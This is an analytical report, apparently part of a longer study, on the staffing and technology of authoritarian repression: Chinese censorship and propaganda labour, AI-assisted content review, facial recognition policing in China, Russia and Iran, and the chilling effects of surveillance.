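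The study can't settle the matter for any one weapon, because it measured violence in general and police use more force on crowds they already expect to be difficult. Having tear gas also doesn't stop a ruler from shooting protesters when he is frightened enough, as in January 2026, when Iran's security forces killed thousands.

Gas can also create work, because police who can clear a crowd easily may clear crowds they would once have left alone. Worthington-Evans liked gas partly because police could use it early. Feigenbaum, quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, has argued that police use riot control agents more often to suppress expression than to stop riots.

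### Gas from drones

An officer with a gas gun has to stand within range of stones, so he needs others with shields to protect him, but a drone pilot can stand several hundred metres back. In 2014 the South African company Desert Wolf said it had sold a mining company 25 drones that fire pepper balls. The buyer was much like Lake Erie's customers in the 1930s.

Israel made the first well-known use of drones against large crowds in 2018, when it used them to drop tear gas on Palestinians protesting at the Gaza border fence. The drones could reach people far behind the front of the crowd. Israeli snipers also kept firing on protesters, and a United Nations inquiry found that live ammunition killed 183 of the 189 Palestinians who died at the protests that year.

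In February 2024 police in the Indian state of Haryana dropped tear gas from drones on farmers marching towards Delhi. Some farmers flew kites to tangle the rotors. The state also put up concrete barriers and deployed more than a hundred companies of police and paramilitaries. The farmers didn't reach Delhi, but they camped at the border for thirteen months. In March 2025 police in neighbouring Punjab detained their leaders and sent in officers on foot, with bulldozers, to clear the camps.

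## Internet censorship and state propaganda in China

Besides breaking up crowds, China's government tries to stop them from forming, partly by making internet companies remove posts about protests before many people see them. Software scans most of what people post, but human censors have always made many of the decisions about what to remove.

Many of these censors work for private companies, which have to hire and pay them because Chinese law makes companies responsible for what their users publish. The government closed Fanfou, the country's first microblogging site, for 16 months after users posted about the 2009 riots in Urumqi, according to *The business of censorship* by the Committee to Protect Journalists, a press freedom organisation. The government also avoids giving companies a complete list of forbidden words. Batke and Edelson point out in *Service-Level Censorship* that a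 company with such a list could excuse any lapse by saying the word wasn't on it. Companies therefore have to guess, and they often remove too much.

### What happens to a post

To see how the system works, King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China*, set up their own social media site inside China. They bought standard forum software and asked the supplier's support staff how to keep the site acceptable to the government. Only the researchers could see the site. They found that a post usually goes through these steps:

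1. Software checks the post, usually against a list of keywords, and either publishes it or holds it.
2. If the software publishes the post, a censor may read it within about 24 hours and either leave it up or delete it.
3. If the software holds the post, a censor reads it, usually within a day or two, and either publishes or deletes it.
4. The site may also block the user's account.

King and colleagues then ran an experiment on 100 real sites between April and July 2013. They had Chinese speakers write 1,200 posts, some about protests and similar events, such as a village's fight over farmland taken for a golf course, and others about ordinary news. For each event, some posts supported the government and some criticised it. The researchers randomly assigned the posts to accounts and tracked which ones disappeared.

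Censors were 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to remove posts about protests and other collective action than posts about other news. They removed posts that supported the government about as often as posts that criticised it. Their main concern was whether a post might help bring people out to protest.

Software held 40% of the posts for review, and 63% of those never appeared. But almost all of the difference in censorship between posts about protests and other posts came from human censors, because the software's keyword lists were too crude to tell them apart. "Corruption" was one of the words that seemed to trigger a hold, so the software also held posts praising the government's anti-corruption drive.

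King and colleagues think censors look for a sudden burst of posts on one subject, decide whether the event behind it could lead to protests, and if so remove all posts about it. One decision can then cover thousands of posts, and junior staff can apply it without judging each writer's politics. This may be a large part of why the system needs relatively few people.

The experiment is from 2013, and censors may tolerate less criticism now. In 2022 Buick lost its place at a Shanghai car show over an advertisement for a seat so comfortable you wouldn't want to leave it. Censors read this as a joke about President Xi Jinping staying in power for life, according to Open Technology Fund's *A Silent, Silencing Industry* (2025).

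### How many people it took

A software supplier advised King and colleagues to hire two or three censors for every 50,000 users, and from this they estimated that companies employed 50,000 to 75,000 censors. A year earlier, *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) had estimated that a large site employed up to about 1,000. China then had about 1.36 billion people.

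| Group, early 2010s | Estimated number | Per 1,000 inhabitants |
|---|---|---|
| Censors inside companies | 50,000–75,000 | 0.04–0.06 |
| Internet police | 20,000–50,000 | 0.01–0.04 |
| Paid commentators | 250,000–300,000 | 0.18–0.22 |
| Total | 320,000–425,000 | 0.24–0.31 |

The talk also gave a figure of about 200,000 government censors, which may overlap with the other figures. Even if they are all added together, the total is below 0.5 per 1,000 people, while the Stasi had 5.5 full-time employees per 1,000.

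A closer comparison is with the Stasi departments that opened letters and tapped telephones, which had about 3,000 staff, or 0.18 per 1,000 East Germans. China had between 0.05 and 0.09 company censors and internet police per 1,000 people, although Chinese users wrote far more online than East Germans sent by mail. China needed proportionally fewer staff partly because it used software and partly because reading a public post takes much less work than opening a sealed letter.

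The estimate for companies may be too high. Weibo, a site much like Twitter, had 50 to 100 million daily users, so it would have needed 2,000 to 6,000 censors under the supplier's advice. But a man who worked in its censorship department counted about 150.

### Weibo's censors and the price of labour

This former censor gave CPJ several hundred pages of internal orders from 2011 to 2014 and described his work in its interview *Read and delete*. CPJ could not verify his account, and Weibo's parent company, Sina, declined to comment on the documents. Some orders match government directives that *China Digital Times* had published separately.

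At its peak in 2012–13, Weibo's censorship department had about ten managers in Beijing who made the broad decisions and about 150 men in Tianjin who carried them out. Four teams took turns, each working a ten-hour day shift and a fourteen-hour night shift every four days, and a fifth team looked for posts the others had missed. An algorithm flagged suspicious posts, and the staff decided what to do with them. Former Weibo censors told Reuters that the department processed about 3 million posts a day. With about 35 people on duty at a time, each would have had to handle about one post per second, so they must have dealt with many posts in bulk.

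Weibo's censorship department had planned to computerise more of this work. The former censor said the plans failed mainly because they cost too much, and manual labour in Tianjin was cheaper.

The automation they did have could also add to the work. Sina's list of sensitive words grew from 2,000 to over 10,000 while he was there. In 2011 activists used "McDonald's" and "combo No. 3" as code words for planned protests, and both stayed on the list until the end of 2012, so the software kept flagging harmless posts about lunch that people had to clear. He thought the censorship got worse as the list grew.

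The timing of deletions also suggested that people were involved. A 2013 study reported by China Digital Times found that deletions on Weibo continued around the clock but dipped early in the morning and at about seven in the evening, during the national news.

### Companies that don't fully obey

Human censors at profit-making companies may not remove everything the government wants removed, a milder version of the problem that rulers have with soldiers. The companies want to keep their users, and heavy censorship drives users away. During a dispute over press freedom in January 2013, Weibo's managers told staff to hide the most extreme posts but "do not overkill", and to be no stricter than a competitor, Tencent. Miller (2018) argues in *The limits of commercialized censorship in China* that the differing interests of companies and the government explain much of the criticism that survives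 on Chinese sites. Others had attributed its survival to deliberate government tolerance or a lack of capacity.

Individual censors also disobeyed. The former Weibo employee helped people recover deleted accounts and taught them how to get around the sensitive words before he resigned. But a censor who quits is easy to replace, and censors are unarmed. The government mainly worries about the companies, and it has begun to automate checking them. In 2020 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, hired a research institute to build a system that posts forbidden material on commercial platforms to test how they respond.

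Censors also pass information to the police. Weibo's staff compiled forms recording deleted posts, and headquarters sent the forms to the Beijing police. The former censor recalled a manager saying that the police needed them to arrest people.

### The people who write the propaganda

The government also writes its own posts. Critics call the writers the "50-cent party", after a rumour that the government pays them half a yuan per post. Most journalists and scholars believed that these commentators argued with the government's critics.

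*How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) examines leaked emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 468,000 people in southern China. The emails contained 43,757 fabricated posts from 2013 and 2014. More than 200 government agencies, including the tax bureau, sports bureau and local court, produced 99.3% of them. King and colleagues found no sign of bots, and no sign that anyone received the rumored 50 cents a post or any other extra pay. Government employees seem to have written the posts as part of their ordinary jobs.

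About 80% of the posts were cheerleading, such as praise for revolutionary martyrs, and almost none were arguments with anyone. The posts came in bursts. On the day of deadly riots in Shanshan, Xinjiang, in 2013, the Zhanggong office emailed its superiors at 8 p.m. to report that it had produced hundreds of posts about subjects such as local economic development. King and colleagues conclude that the aim was to distract people, which fits the timing, though that aim isn't stated outright in the emails.

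King, Pan and Roberts estimate that the Chinese government fabricated about 448 million social media posts a year nationwide. This estimate is much less certain than their findings about Zhanggong, the district whose leaked archive they studied. Scaling up the leaked posts by population alone gives only about 70 million a year, so the larger figure depends on assumptions about posts outside the archive.

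At two minutes each, 448 million posts would take only about 7,500 people working full time for a year. If 250,000 to 300,000 people shared the work, each would write four or five posts a day. The government could do this without hiring anyone, because it already employed people who could not easily refuse a small extra task.

### What language models do now

Language models, programs that learn to read and write from huge amounts of text, could take over much of the reading and writing these people do. Companies that sell such tools have a reason to exaggerate, so the source of each claim matters.

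The best-documented arrangement is one in which software filters content before people check it. The streaming company Huya told American regulators in its 2020 filing that AI screened its live streams before passing material to a manual team. A censor at a large search engine told an interviewer in 2024 that AI blocked much of the material before he and his colleagues saw it. Front-line staff there still each checked more than 10,000 items a day, or about one every three seconds over an eight-hour shift.

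In *The party's AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) conclude that AI now does much of China's online censorship but has not replaced people. Their evidence that people still review content is about 100 Chinese job advertisements from 2025. The employers asked for "political acumen" and sensitivity to news, and often expected reviewers to correct the software's mistakes so that engineers could improve it.

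Evidence of what censorship and opinion-monitoring software can do comes largely from the companies that sell it. Baidu says that its system sorts content into queues and leaves satire and coded speech to people. Eefung, a smaller company that monitors public opinion for government and business clients, advertises a tool that makes writing reports more than ten times as efficient. Nobody outside these companies has published a test of such claims. Baidu's claim is easier to believe because the company admits its product's limits and job advertisements describe the same division of labour.

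In early 2025 Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found hundreds of gigabytes of data on an unsecured server linked to Baidu. China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025) describes the data as a collection of articles, each paired with an instruction for a language model to sort it into one of 38 categories for "public opinion monitoring services". Military news, social problems and current affairs had the highest priority. When the China Media Project's researchers tried the instruction on Baidu's chatbot, it returned a category. They could not confirm who had made the data or why. The leak is good evidence that somebody was automating a clerk's sorting work, but it doesn't show how many clerks, if any, lost their jobs or whether anyone deleted the articles as a result.

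The evidence on propaganda comes from documents and AI companies' records. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) discusses leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company with links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, that describe AI-based influence operations on Western social media. Internal documents are better evidence than advertising, but companies can overstate their success in them too.

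OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, reported in February 2025 that it had banned accounts, probably Chinese, that used ChatGPT to work on a tool for tracking posts about China on Western social media. In June 2025 it described another operation that it traced to China. The operators used ChatGPT to write comments and draft a performance review, so at least some of them still reported to superiors. These reports cover only what people did with OpenAI's products, and Chinese operators can use Chinese models that no foreign company monitors.

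Language models may also spread the government's views without anyone writing posts. Amed and Knockel (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLM*, warn that a model trained on censored text is more likely to agree with the state. If so, censors' deletions in 2013 may still have a small effect on what chatbots write today. Waight (2026) argues that this influence gives governments a stronger reason to control the media.

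### Have the censors lost their jobs?

Until 2022 the demand for human censors was growing. A study sponsored by the Open Technology Fund, an American organisation that supports internet freedom, counted more than 1.7 million online advertisements for censorship-related jobs between 2015 and 2022. One advertisement can cover several jobs or none, so this is not a headcount. At first, censorship was mostly a part-time duty for editors and website managers, but by 2018 most of the advertised jobs were full time. Video sites hired the most, because video is the hardest material to check. In 2019 a Chinese news outlet reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had more than 3,000 censors in one city, about twenty times as many as Weibo had at its peak.

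Before they could automate the work, companies cut costs by moving jobs from Beijing and the coast to inland provinces such as Sichuan, where wages were lower. They hired through more than 3,000 staffing firms. The study found no evidence that advances in text or image analysis had much effect on hiring. Only about 1% of the job advertisements required Communist Party membership, so companies evidently did not think the work needed unusual loyalty.

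The study ended in 2022, just as chatbots arrived. By 2025 a typical advertisement for reviewers offered 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840), below the average wage in big cities. If a reviewer checks 10,000 items a day for 22 days a month, each item costs the company 0.2 to 0.4 US cents in wages. Chinese companies already sell language models that can read a short text for less, so cost, which saved the Weibo jobs, is probably no longer a reason to employ people to check short, simple posts.

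The argument that censorship needs fewer people is weaker for those who handle difficult cases, because users keep inventing slang and the government keeps changing what it forbids. Carnegie Endowment (2026), a report from the American think tank, describes attempts to fill gaps in the training data with posts from Western platforms. These posts help only partly because people in China discuss politics in different terms. Foreign workers hired to write examples often don't know the slang either. A company that could be shut down over one missed post also has good reason to pay a person to check again.

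New material can also create jobs. When American users flocked to the Chinese app RedNote in early 2025, the company began recruiting English-speaking moderators through outsourcing firms, and ChinaFile reports that it was still looking for reviewers in May. Other employers advertised for people who could read Uyghur and Tibetan, which commercial Chinese models handle badly, although state-funded laboratories are building models for these languages. AI models also create work for people, since a 2025 national standard calls for AI companies to manually inspect at least 4,000 items from each set of training data for forbidden content.

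No count published since 2022 shows whether the number of censors is falling, but figures for related jobs suggest that it could be. Caixin Global's *How AI Is Rewiring White-Collar Work in China* (2026) reports that demand in the first quarter of 2026 was 29% lower than a year earlier for editors and 23% lower for customer service staff, though the economy was also slowing. Some companies advertise censorship jobs as customer service, so the customer service figure may include a few censors.

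A Hangzhou court ruled in favour of a senior employee whose company had replaced him with AI (Pak, 2026, *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI*). *Chinese courts rule AI replacement is not legal grounds for firing workers* (CCStartup, 2026), a less reliable source, reports that he earned 25,000 yuan a month and that his job included filtering sensitive content out of language models' answers. If so, AI replaced one of the better-paid people responsible for supervising it, while companies were still advertising for reviewers at a quarter of his salary or less.

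## Cameras and facial recognition in policing: China and Iran

Software now deletes much of what Chinese censors used to delete by hand. Police work is harder to automate, because facial recognition can identify a person but somebody still has to make the arrest. Chinese police have bought many cameras and facial recognition systems since about 2013, and the records of those purchases are the best direct evidence on whether AI has already reduced the number of enforcers.

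### Did police with facial recognition hire fewer people?

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) examined nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people. The researchers compared these purchases with police recruitment in each prefecture, an administrative area averaging about four million inhabitants.

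Prefectures that bought more of this technology hired fewer police the following year. An increase in contracts of one standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely figures are spread, was associated with about six fewer hires, or 10% of the average prefecture's 59 a year. The margin of error runs from about 13 fewer hires to no change. Desk jobs also made up a slightly larger share of the new posts, as expected if software takes over some of the watching that patrol officers did and other staff check its results.

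Six fewer hires a year is a small change for a prefecture of four million people. Even if the fall lasted ten years, the prefecture would have about 60 fewer police than it otherwise would, or 0.015 per 1,000 inhabitants. The study also can't rule out that departments that were already modernising bought software and cut patrol jobs at the same time.

### Using the weather to test the effect on unrest

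The same study has stronger evidence that facial recognition reduced unrest. Simply comparing prefectures would be misleading because police buy more facial recognition after unrest, so those with the most cameras might have the most protests even if the cameras reduced unrest.

Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which police purchases can't affect. They took 9,267 news reports of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and used a statistical program to search 18 kinds of weather data for conditions that predicted them. The strongest predictor was thunder on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. They used these results to predict the amount of unrest in each prefecture in each quarter. They then tested if weather that usually brings unrest brought less of it where the police already had more facial recognition.

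An increase of one standard deviation in past purchases cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter, for example from four added incidents to three. The reduction was more than half where police had bought both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras, while cameras alone made no difference. Purchases of the same technology by banks, hospitals and schools had no clear effect either, so the result probably doesn't come from richer or better-run prefectures buying more technology of every kind.

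The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and the true figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to a half. Only about a quarter of the incidents were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as boycott threats. Beraja and colleagues also don't think AI is the main reason China is politically stable.

### The Golden Shield and the arrests that followed

An earlier Chinese project had the opposite effect on police budgets. The Ministry of Public Security began the Golden Shield in 1998 to connect police databases across the country. Its first phase recorded residents' photographs, addresses and households, and linked these records to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations. When someone blacklisted for petitioning the government bought a train ticket to Beijing, the system alerted police in his home district, who sent officers to stop him.

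About 40 prefectures had finished this phase by the end of 2005, and about 280 had not. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu compared counties in the two groups before and after that date. Counties with the finished system spent an estimated 3.6%, 6.9% or 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts than they otherwise would have, depending on the method. These estimates leave out most of the cost of the Golden Shield itself, which the central government paid. They use only two years of spending data after 2005, and some of the money went to fighting ordinary crime.

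The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties and districts between 2008 and 2012. Human rights organisations recorded about 0.1 more political prisoners a year in each pilot county, compared with an average of 0.13 for all counties. Xu describes this as almost a doubling. It amounts to about one more recorded prisoner per county every ten years, though many prisoners surely went unrecorded. The gap closed in 2017, perhaps because the police had already arrested most of the activists or because the rest had learned to hide.

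Xu argues that surveillance changes which method of control is cheapest. A ruler who can't tell determined opponents from the merely discontented has to buy off everybody, for instance with better welfare. Once he can identify the determined opponents, arresting them costs less. In line with this, welfare and farm spending grew more slowly in the counties that had finished the surveillance system, and this shortfall was about 60% larger than the extra security spending.

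Both studies can be right if the police, like the Stasi with its card indexes, used the labour they saved to pursue more people. Suppose finding an activist takes 20 weeks of police work, and arresting and guarding him takes another 10. If cameras cut the search to 5 weeks, each case takes 15 weeks instead of 30. But if the police pursue three times as many activists, their total work rises by half.

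The two studies also measure different things. Xu looked at databases and early cameras, while Beraja and colleagues looked at facial recognition some ten years later. A police force can hire fewer people while spending more if it buys equipment and recruits better-paid staff. Xu expects digital surveillance to rely less on human agents than the Stasi did, and to make rulers less dependent on the army. He found higher spending and more arrests, but didn't test these predictions.

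### Informants, grid attendants and dirty cameras

Police recruitment figures leave out most of the people who watch the Chinese population. Cheung's interview *Minxin Pei* (2024) is with the political scientist whose book *The Sentinel State* argues that Chinese surveillance depends more on people than on technology. Pei says the security services have few employees for a country of China's size but get help from neighbourhood committees, party branches in villages and factories, and as many as 15 million informants.

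Pei's estimate implies that China has about 11 informants per 1,000 inhabitants, compared with estimates of 7 to 12 for East Germany. If Pei is right, China has about as many informants per head as the Stasi had, despite decades of new technology. Most of them do very little political spying. Only about 3% of what the largest group reports concerns people the government regards as enemies, such as dissidents or followers of the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong. The rest is general news about what might cause trouble. The police run a smaller group, and a police history from Shaanxi province suggests that about 10% of these informants infiltrate gangs, dissident groups and underground churches, while another 40% watch places such as stations and libraries.

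China also uses grid management, which divides neighbourhoods into units of about 1,000 people, or 300 households. A paid attendant patrols each unit and uses a phone app to report problems with traffic, rubbish, safety or public order. Covering the whole country would take about 1.4 million attendants, or 1 per 1,000 inhabitants. That is slightly more than the Stasi's 0.8 operational officers per 1,000, though attendants spend much of their time on matters like rubbish. Pei expects grid management to do better than more technically ambitious schemes, but says paying the attendants and combining their reports are difficult.

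Pei also rejects the idea that high technology saves money. China is dusty, so cameras need constant cleaning, as well as repairs and upgrades. Local governments, which are short of money, pay for 85% of domestic security. But upkeep probably doesn't take much labour. The average prefecture bought about 60,000 cameras between 2013 and 2019. If each needed half an hour of cleaning and checking a year, that would take 15 full-time workers, who wouldn't need to be very loyal to the ruler.

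Pei shows that the Chinese system still uses a great many people, but his case that it needs them all is weaker. The party had informants long before it had facial recognition, and it may keep them because they cost little. Pei also thinks technology makes the Chinese system much more powerful than the Stasi. Police in Shanghai can tell that a visitor has arrived from Beijing as soon as he turns on his phone. East Germany would have needed somebody to follow him to learn that.

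Pei sees two main limits. People can avoid some of the technology, for example by wearing a mask or wrapping a phone in foil, though companies have trained their systems on masked faces since the pandemic. More importantly, the system watches people the government already suspects. He estimates that the blacklist covers about 1% of the population, or 14 million people, and thinks an economic slump that raised it to 2% could overwhelm the system.

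### Finding known opponents in the Moscow metro

Facial recognition is most useful to police who already know whom they want. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. The Russian system, Sfera, runs in the Moscow metro, where the city presented it as a way for passengers to pay with their faces. By 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. They also arrested past protesters ahead of big holidays, when no protest was under way.

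Sfera found these people in a city of some 13 million, which would otherwise have taken informants or teams of officers outside their homes. Officers still had to stop them, but this number of arrests needs very few police.

The comparison covers how governments built and supervised the systems, not how many staff each one replaced. It shows that such tools aren't limited to dictatorships. Police in Britain use vans with live facial recognition, guided by a patchwork of recommendations rather than a specific law. Amsterdam built a system to detect welfare fraud but dropped it after tests showed that it wrongly flagged foreigners more often than Dutch citizens.

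### The arithmetic of rare threats

Searching a whole population for opponents nobody has identified yet is much harder. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, give the example of a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and classifies each person correctly 99% of the time. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also wrongly flag 1% of the other 999,990 people, or about 10,000. Only about one in a thousand of the people it flags is a threat.

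The police then have to ignore the alarms or spend their time checking harmless people, who may turn against the government as a result. How much time this takes depends on how long each check lasts and how often the system repeats the search. The table shows how many full-time officers would be needed just to check the false alarms, if each works 2,000 hours a year:

| How often the system scans a million people | 10 minutes per alarm | 1 hour per alarm | 8 hours per alarm |
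|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 1 | 5 | 40 |
| Once a week | 43 | 260 | 2,080 |
| Every day | 304 | 1,825 | 14,600 |

The figures range from almost zero to 14.6 officers per 1,000 inhabitants, which is not far below the ratio Britain kept in Malaya. The bottom row is probably too high, because a daily scan would keep flagging many of the same people, and the police would only need to clear them once. So the rarity of threats doesn't by itself mean that AI surveillance needs a large staff.

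Better evidence would also reduce the burden. If the police ran a second test that was also 99% accurate, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's, only about 100 harmless people would fail both, and the two together would still catch nearly all of the ten threats. In practice the mistakes would overlap, since someone who travels a lot may look suspicious in both phone records and ticket sales.

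AI can also do some of the checking. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that it can sort leads to speed up human review. A language model could read the file behind each alarm for a few cents, and if it correctly dismissed nine alarms in ten, officers would have 1,000 left to check. The proportion of false alarms depends on the error rate as well as on how rare threats are, and better data can lower the error rate. This is a reason to doubt Anastasopoulos and Lian's claim that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events.

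Two of their other arguments are harder to answer. People change their habits once they learn what the system looks for, so its information goes out of date. Local officials also manipulate the figures to please their superiors, playing down trouble when Beijing wants stability and exaggerating it when Beijing wants vigilance. More accurate software wouldn't fix either problem if its training data were false.

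### Governments that accept the errors

A government can also save labour by checking alarms carelessly. The Israeli military used a system called Lavender to recommend people in Gaza as targets. According to Sania and colleagues, the military says that analysts verified the targets under international law, but investigative reports found that they spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The system reportedly got 10% of its identifications wrong. At 20 seconds each, one analyst could check 10,000 alarms in 56 hours. This is an extreme case, because an army was choosing whom to bomb in wartime, but police officers with a quota could also rush their checks.

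China built extensive surveillance in Xinjiang, the home of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. A police platform there combines location, medical and electricity records with camera footage and officials' reports, such as who has donated to a mosque. Some of the cameras use software designed to recognise Uyghur faces. But investigators found that the authorities used simple fixed rules, not machine learning, to decide whom to detain. The authorities locked people up on weak grounds, so false positives did not hold them back much.

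Detaining people instead of checking them shifts the work to guards. Locking up all 10,000 harmless people in the example above would take 200 guard posts if each covered 50 prisoners. At five guards per post, that is 1,000 guards, or 1 per 1,000 inhabitants, which is more than most of the staffing figures in the table.

### Crowds in China in 2022 and Iran in 2026

During the coronavirus pandemic, China gave people a colour code on their phones, and a red code could stop them from travelling or leaving home. In 2022, customers who could not withdraw their savings from several rural banks in Henan province planned to travel there to protest. Local officials reportedly turned their codes red. This kept people away from a protest without police having to find or hold them, though staff still had to check codes at stations and entrances.

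The codes worked less well against anger at the restrictions themselves. In November 2022 people in several cities protested against the lockdowns, many holding up blank sheets of paper. Pei says the protests took Beijing by surprise. They began on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty, and local officials in Shanghai waited for instructions while the protests spread. On 7 December the government lifted most of the restrictions. It also detained or pressured some protesters, and its surveillance system is best at finding individuals like these.

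After the nationwide protests of 2022, Iran installed street cameras that used AI to detect women breaking its dress code, which requires them to cover their hair and bodies. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that women kept defying the code in public despite the cameras. A camera can record thousands of offences a day, but if enough people ignore the warnings, the number of people available to punish them limits enforcement.

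In January 2026 millions of Iranians protested across all 31 provinces, in the largest demonstrations since the 1979 revolution. The government put them down with live ammunition and brought in Shia militias from abroad. Like many of Britain's colonial police in Africa, the militiamen were strangers to the people they faced. Estimates of the dead start in the thousands, and Anastasopoulos and Lian say the toll may have exceeded 30,000.

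Iran is weak evidence about what surveillance can do at its best, because its cameras were fairly new and the government had installed them to catch women without headscarves, not to predict an uprising. It shows more clearly that once crowds filled the streets, the outcome depended on whether armed men would fire, as it had in Leipzig in 1989, and in Iran enough of them were willing to.

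## Self-censorship by people who expect to be watched

Surveillance also affects people whom the police never stop. Someone who thinks he is being watched may delete a post, avoid a friend or stay away from a march, and the ruler then needs nobody to find, arrest or guard him. This works only if people believe that they may be seen and that they will be punished if they are.

### Bentham's panopticon

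The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham worked out this idea for prisons in 1787, while his brother Samuel was planning a round building in which one person could supervise many others. In the letters that make up *Panopticon*, Bentham also applied the design to factories, hospitals and schools.

The cells form a ring around a central lodge. Each has a window in the outer wall and an iron grating facing the lodge, so the inspector can see everything the prisoner does by daylight. Blinds hide the inspector, and partitions stop the prisoners from seeing each other. Bentham wrote that ideally somebody would watch every prisoner at every moment. Since that was impossible, each prisoner should always have reason to think somebody was watching, and no way to check.

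A building 100 feet across with four storeys of cells would hold 192 prisoners under one inspector. Staffing that post day and night takes about five people, while guard posts covering 50 prisoners each would need almost four times as many. To save even more, Bentham wanted the head keeper to live in the lodge with a large family, who would watch the prisoners unpaid because they had nothing else to look at. The keeper could also watch his subordinates, which Bentham considered a satisfactory answer to the question of who guards the guards.

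Bentham wanted the inspector to actually watch each prisoner as much as possible, because he didn't think the illusion of being watched was enough by itself. Prisoners would try small offences first and larger ones if nothing happened, and so learn to tell a loose inspection from a strict one. He also assumed that the keepers could punish anyone they caught. For example, they could gag a prisoner who kept making noise, though he thought the threat would probably stop the noise. But his prisoners were already locked up, so punishing them took little effort, while a ruler who wants the same effect across a whole country has to send somebody to make the arrest.

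### Reading Wikipedia after the Snowden leaks

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, had leaked, showing that the agency was collecting internet users' data on a huge scale. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, used the leaks to test whether people read less about sensitive subjects once they know a government may be watching. He chose 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched terrorism keywords, such as "dirty bomb", that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, and counted the articles' monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014.

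Penney fitted one trend to the months before the leaks and another to the months after. Views had been rising by about 41,000 a month. In June 2013 they dropped by almost 700,000, or just under 25%, and then fell by about 26,000 a month. These figures leave out the article on Hamas, which drew very many readers during the Gaza conflicts of 2012 and 2014. Including it raises the immediate drop to over 30% but removes the later decline.

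Part of the drop had other causes. English Wikipedia as a whole lost about 15% of its views that month, which leaves a drop of about 10 percentage points specific to the terrorism articles. Articles on infrastructure, such as bridges, lost only 2%, but those on security agencies lost 19% by one method and 7% by another. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have drawn extra readers to terrorism articles, so some of the June drop may have been the end of that surge. An earlier study that Penney built on found a 5% fall in Google searches for sensitive terms. A true effect of 5 to 10% seems more likely than 25%.

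Even a fall of that size is notable, because reading an encyclopedia is legal and nobody was threatening the readers. The agency had been collecting data for years, but readers could react only after newspapers reported it. A ruler who wants people to censor themselves therefore has to make his surveillance public, while one who wants to catch them does better to keep it secret.

### Human and digital watchers

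East Germans knew that the Stasi had informants, and the effects of this surveillance outlasted the Stasi. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, compared East German counties that had different numbers of informants per head. Counties with more informants may have differed in other ways too, so they focused on counties on either side of the borders between Stasi districts, where the number of informants could change abruptly for administrative reasons. After reunification, people in the more heavily infiltrated counties trusted each other and public institutions less, and earned less. In a 2016 version of the study, Lichter and colleagues also found higher unemployment, less self-employment and more people moving away through the 1990s and 2000s.

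Distrust helps a ruler, because people who suspect each other find it hard to organise. But it also makes the country poorer and the ruler less popular. According to Xu's *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, cameras and software may deter people while doing less of this damage. In March 2019 Xu gave paper questionnaires to 539 students at two Chinese universities. The students read about a university that had moved students into a worse dormitory and refused to refund the difference in price, and about a plan to petition the Ministry of Education. Xu reminded them that protesters could face interrogation and a mark on their record. Xu then told some students that the university used informants, others that it monitored students digitally, and the rest that it did not know who was taking part.

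| Effect compared with no surveillance | Informants | Digital surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in fellow students (0–10, average 6.1) | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| Approval of the university (0–10, average 5.2) | −1.4 | no clear effect |
| Share of other students expected to join (average 43.7%) | −17.9 points | −15.8 points |

Digital surveillance discouraged students from protesting about as much as informants did, but it reduced their trust in the university and their approval of it less. Students became less willing to protest mainly because they expected fewer others to join, and their loss of trust had little effect.

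The experiment has limits. The protest was imaginary and took place online, where digital monitoring is an obvious threat. Every student read about the punishments, so the experiment didn't test surveillance without them. Xu also studied the aftermath of the August 2015 explosions at the port of Tianjin, which killed 173 people and were followed by a large increase in online surveillance and censorship by the government. A national survey was under way at the time. People who answered it after the explosions were less confident that they could speak freely or petition the government than those who answered before, but they trusted each other just as much. The disaster itself may explain part of the difference.

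Xu concludes that digital surveillance can spread quickly because it meets little resistance, but that may depend on people not thinking about its purpose. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, asked over 2,000 people in China about four measures, ranging from cameras in public places to monitoring of phone activity. Telling people that the state used such tools for mass monitoring and targeted repression reduced support, especially for the more intrusive measures. *Knowing Is Disturbing*, based on a survey experiment and 50 interviews in China, similarly found that learning about digital control sharply reduced positive emotions. Publicity that makes people afraid of surveillance can therefore also reduce their support for it.

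### Why the fear fades

Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, studied two pilot surveillance projects in China that happened to coincide with two national surveys. People complied more when the surveillance was new, but the increase faded, and strengthening the system did not bring it back. Chen and Zhan's explanation is that people get used to surveillance and revise their estimate of the risk. Bentham's prisoners similarly gauge the risk by testing the inspector with small offences.

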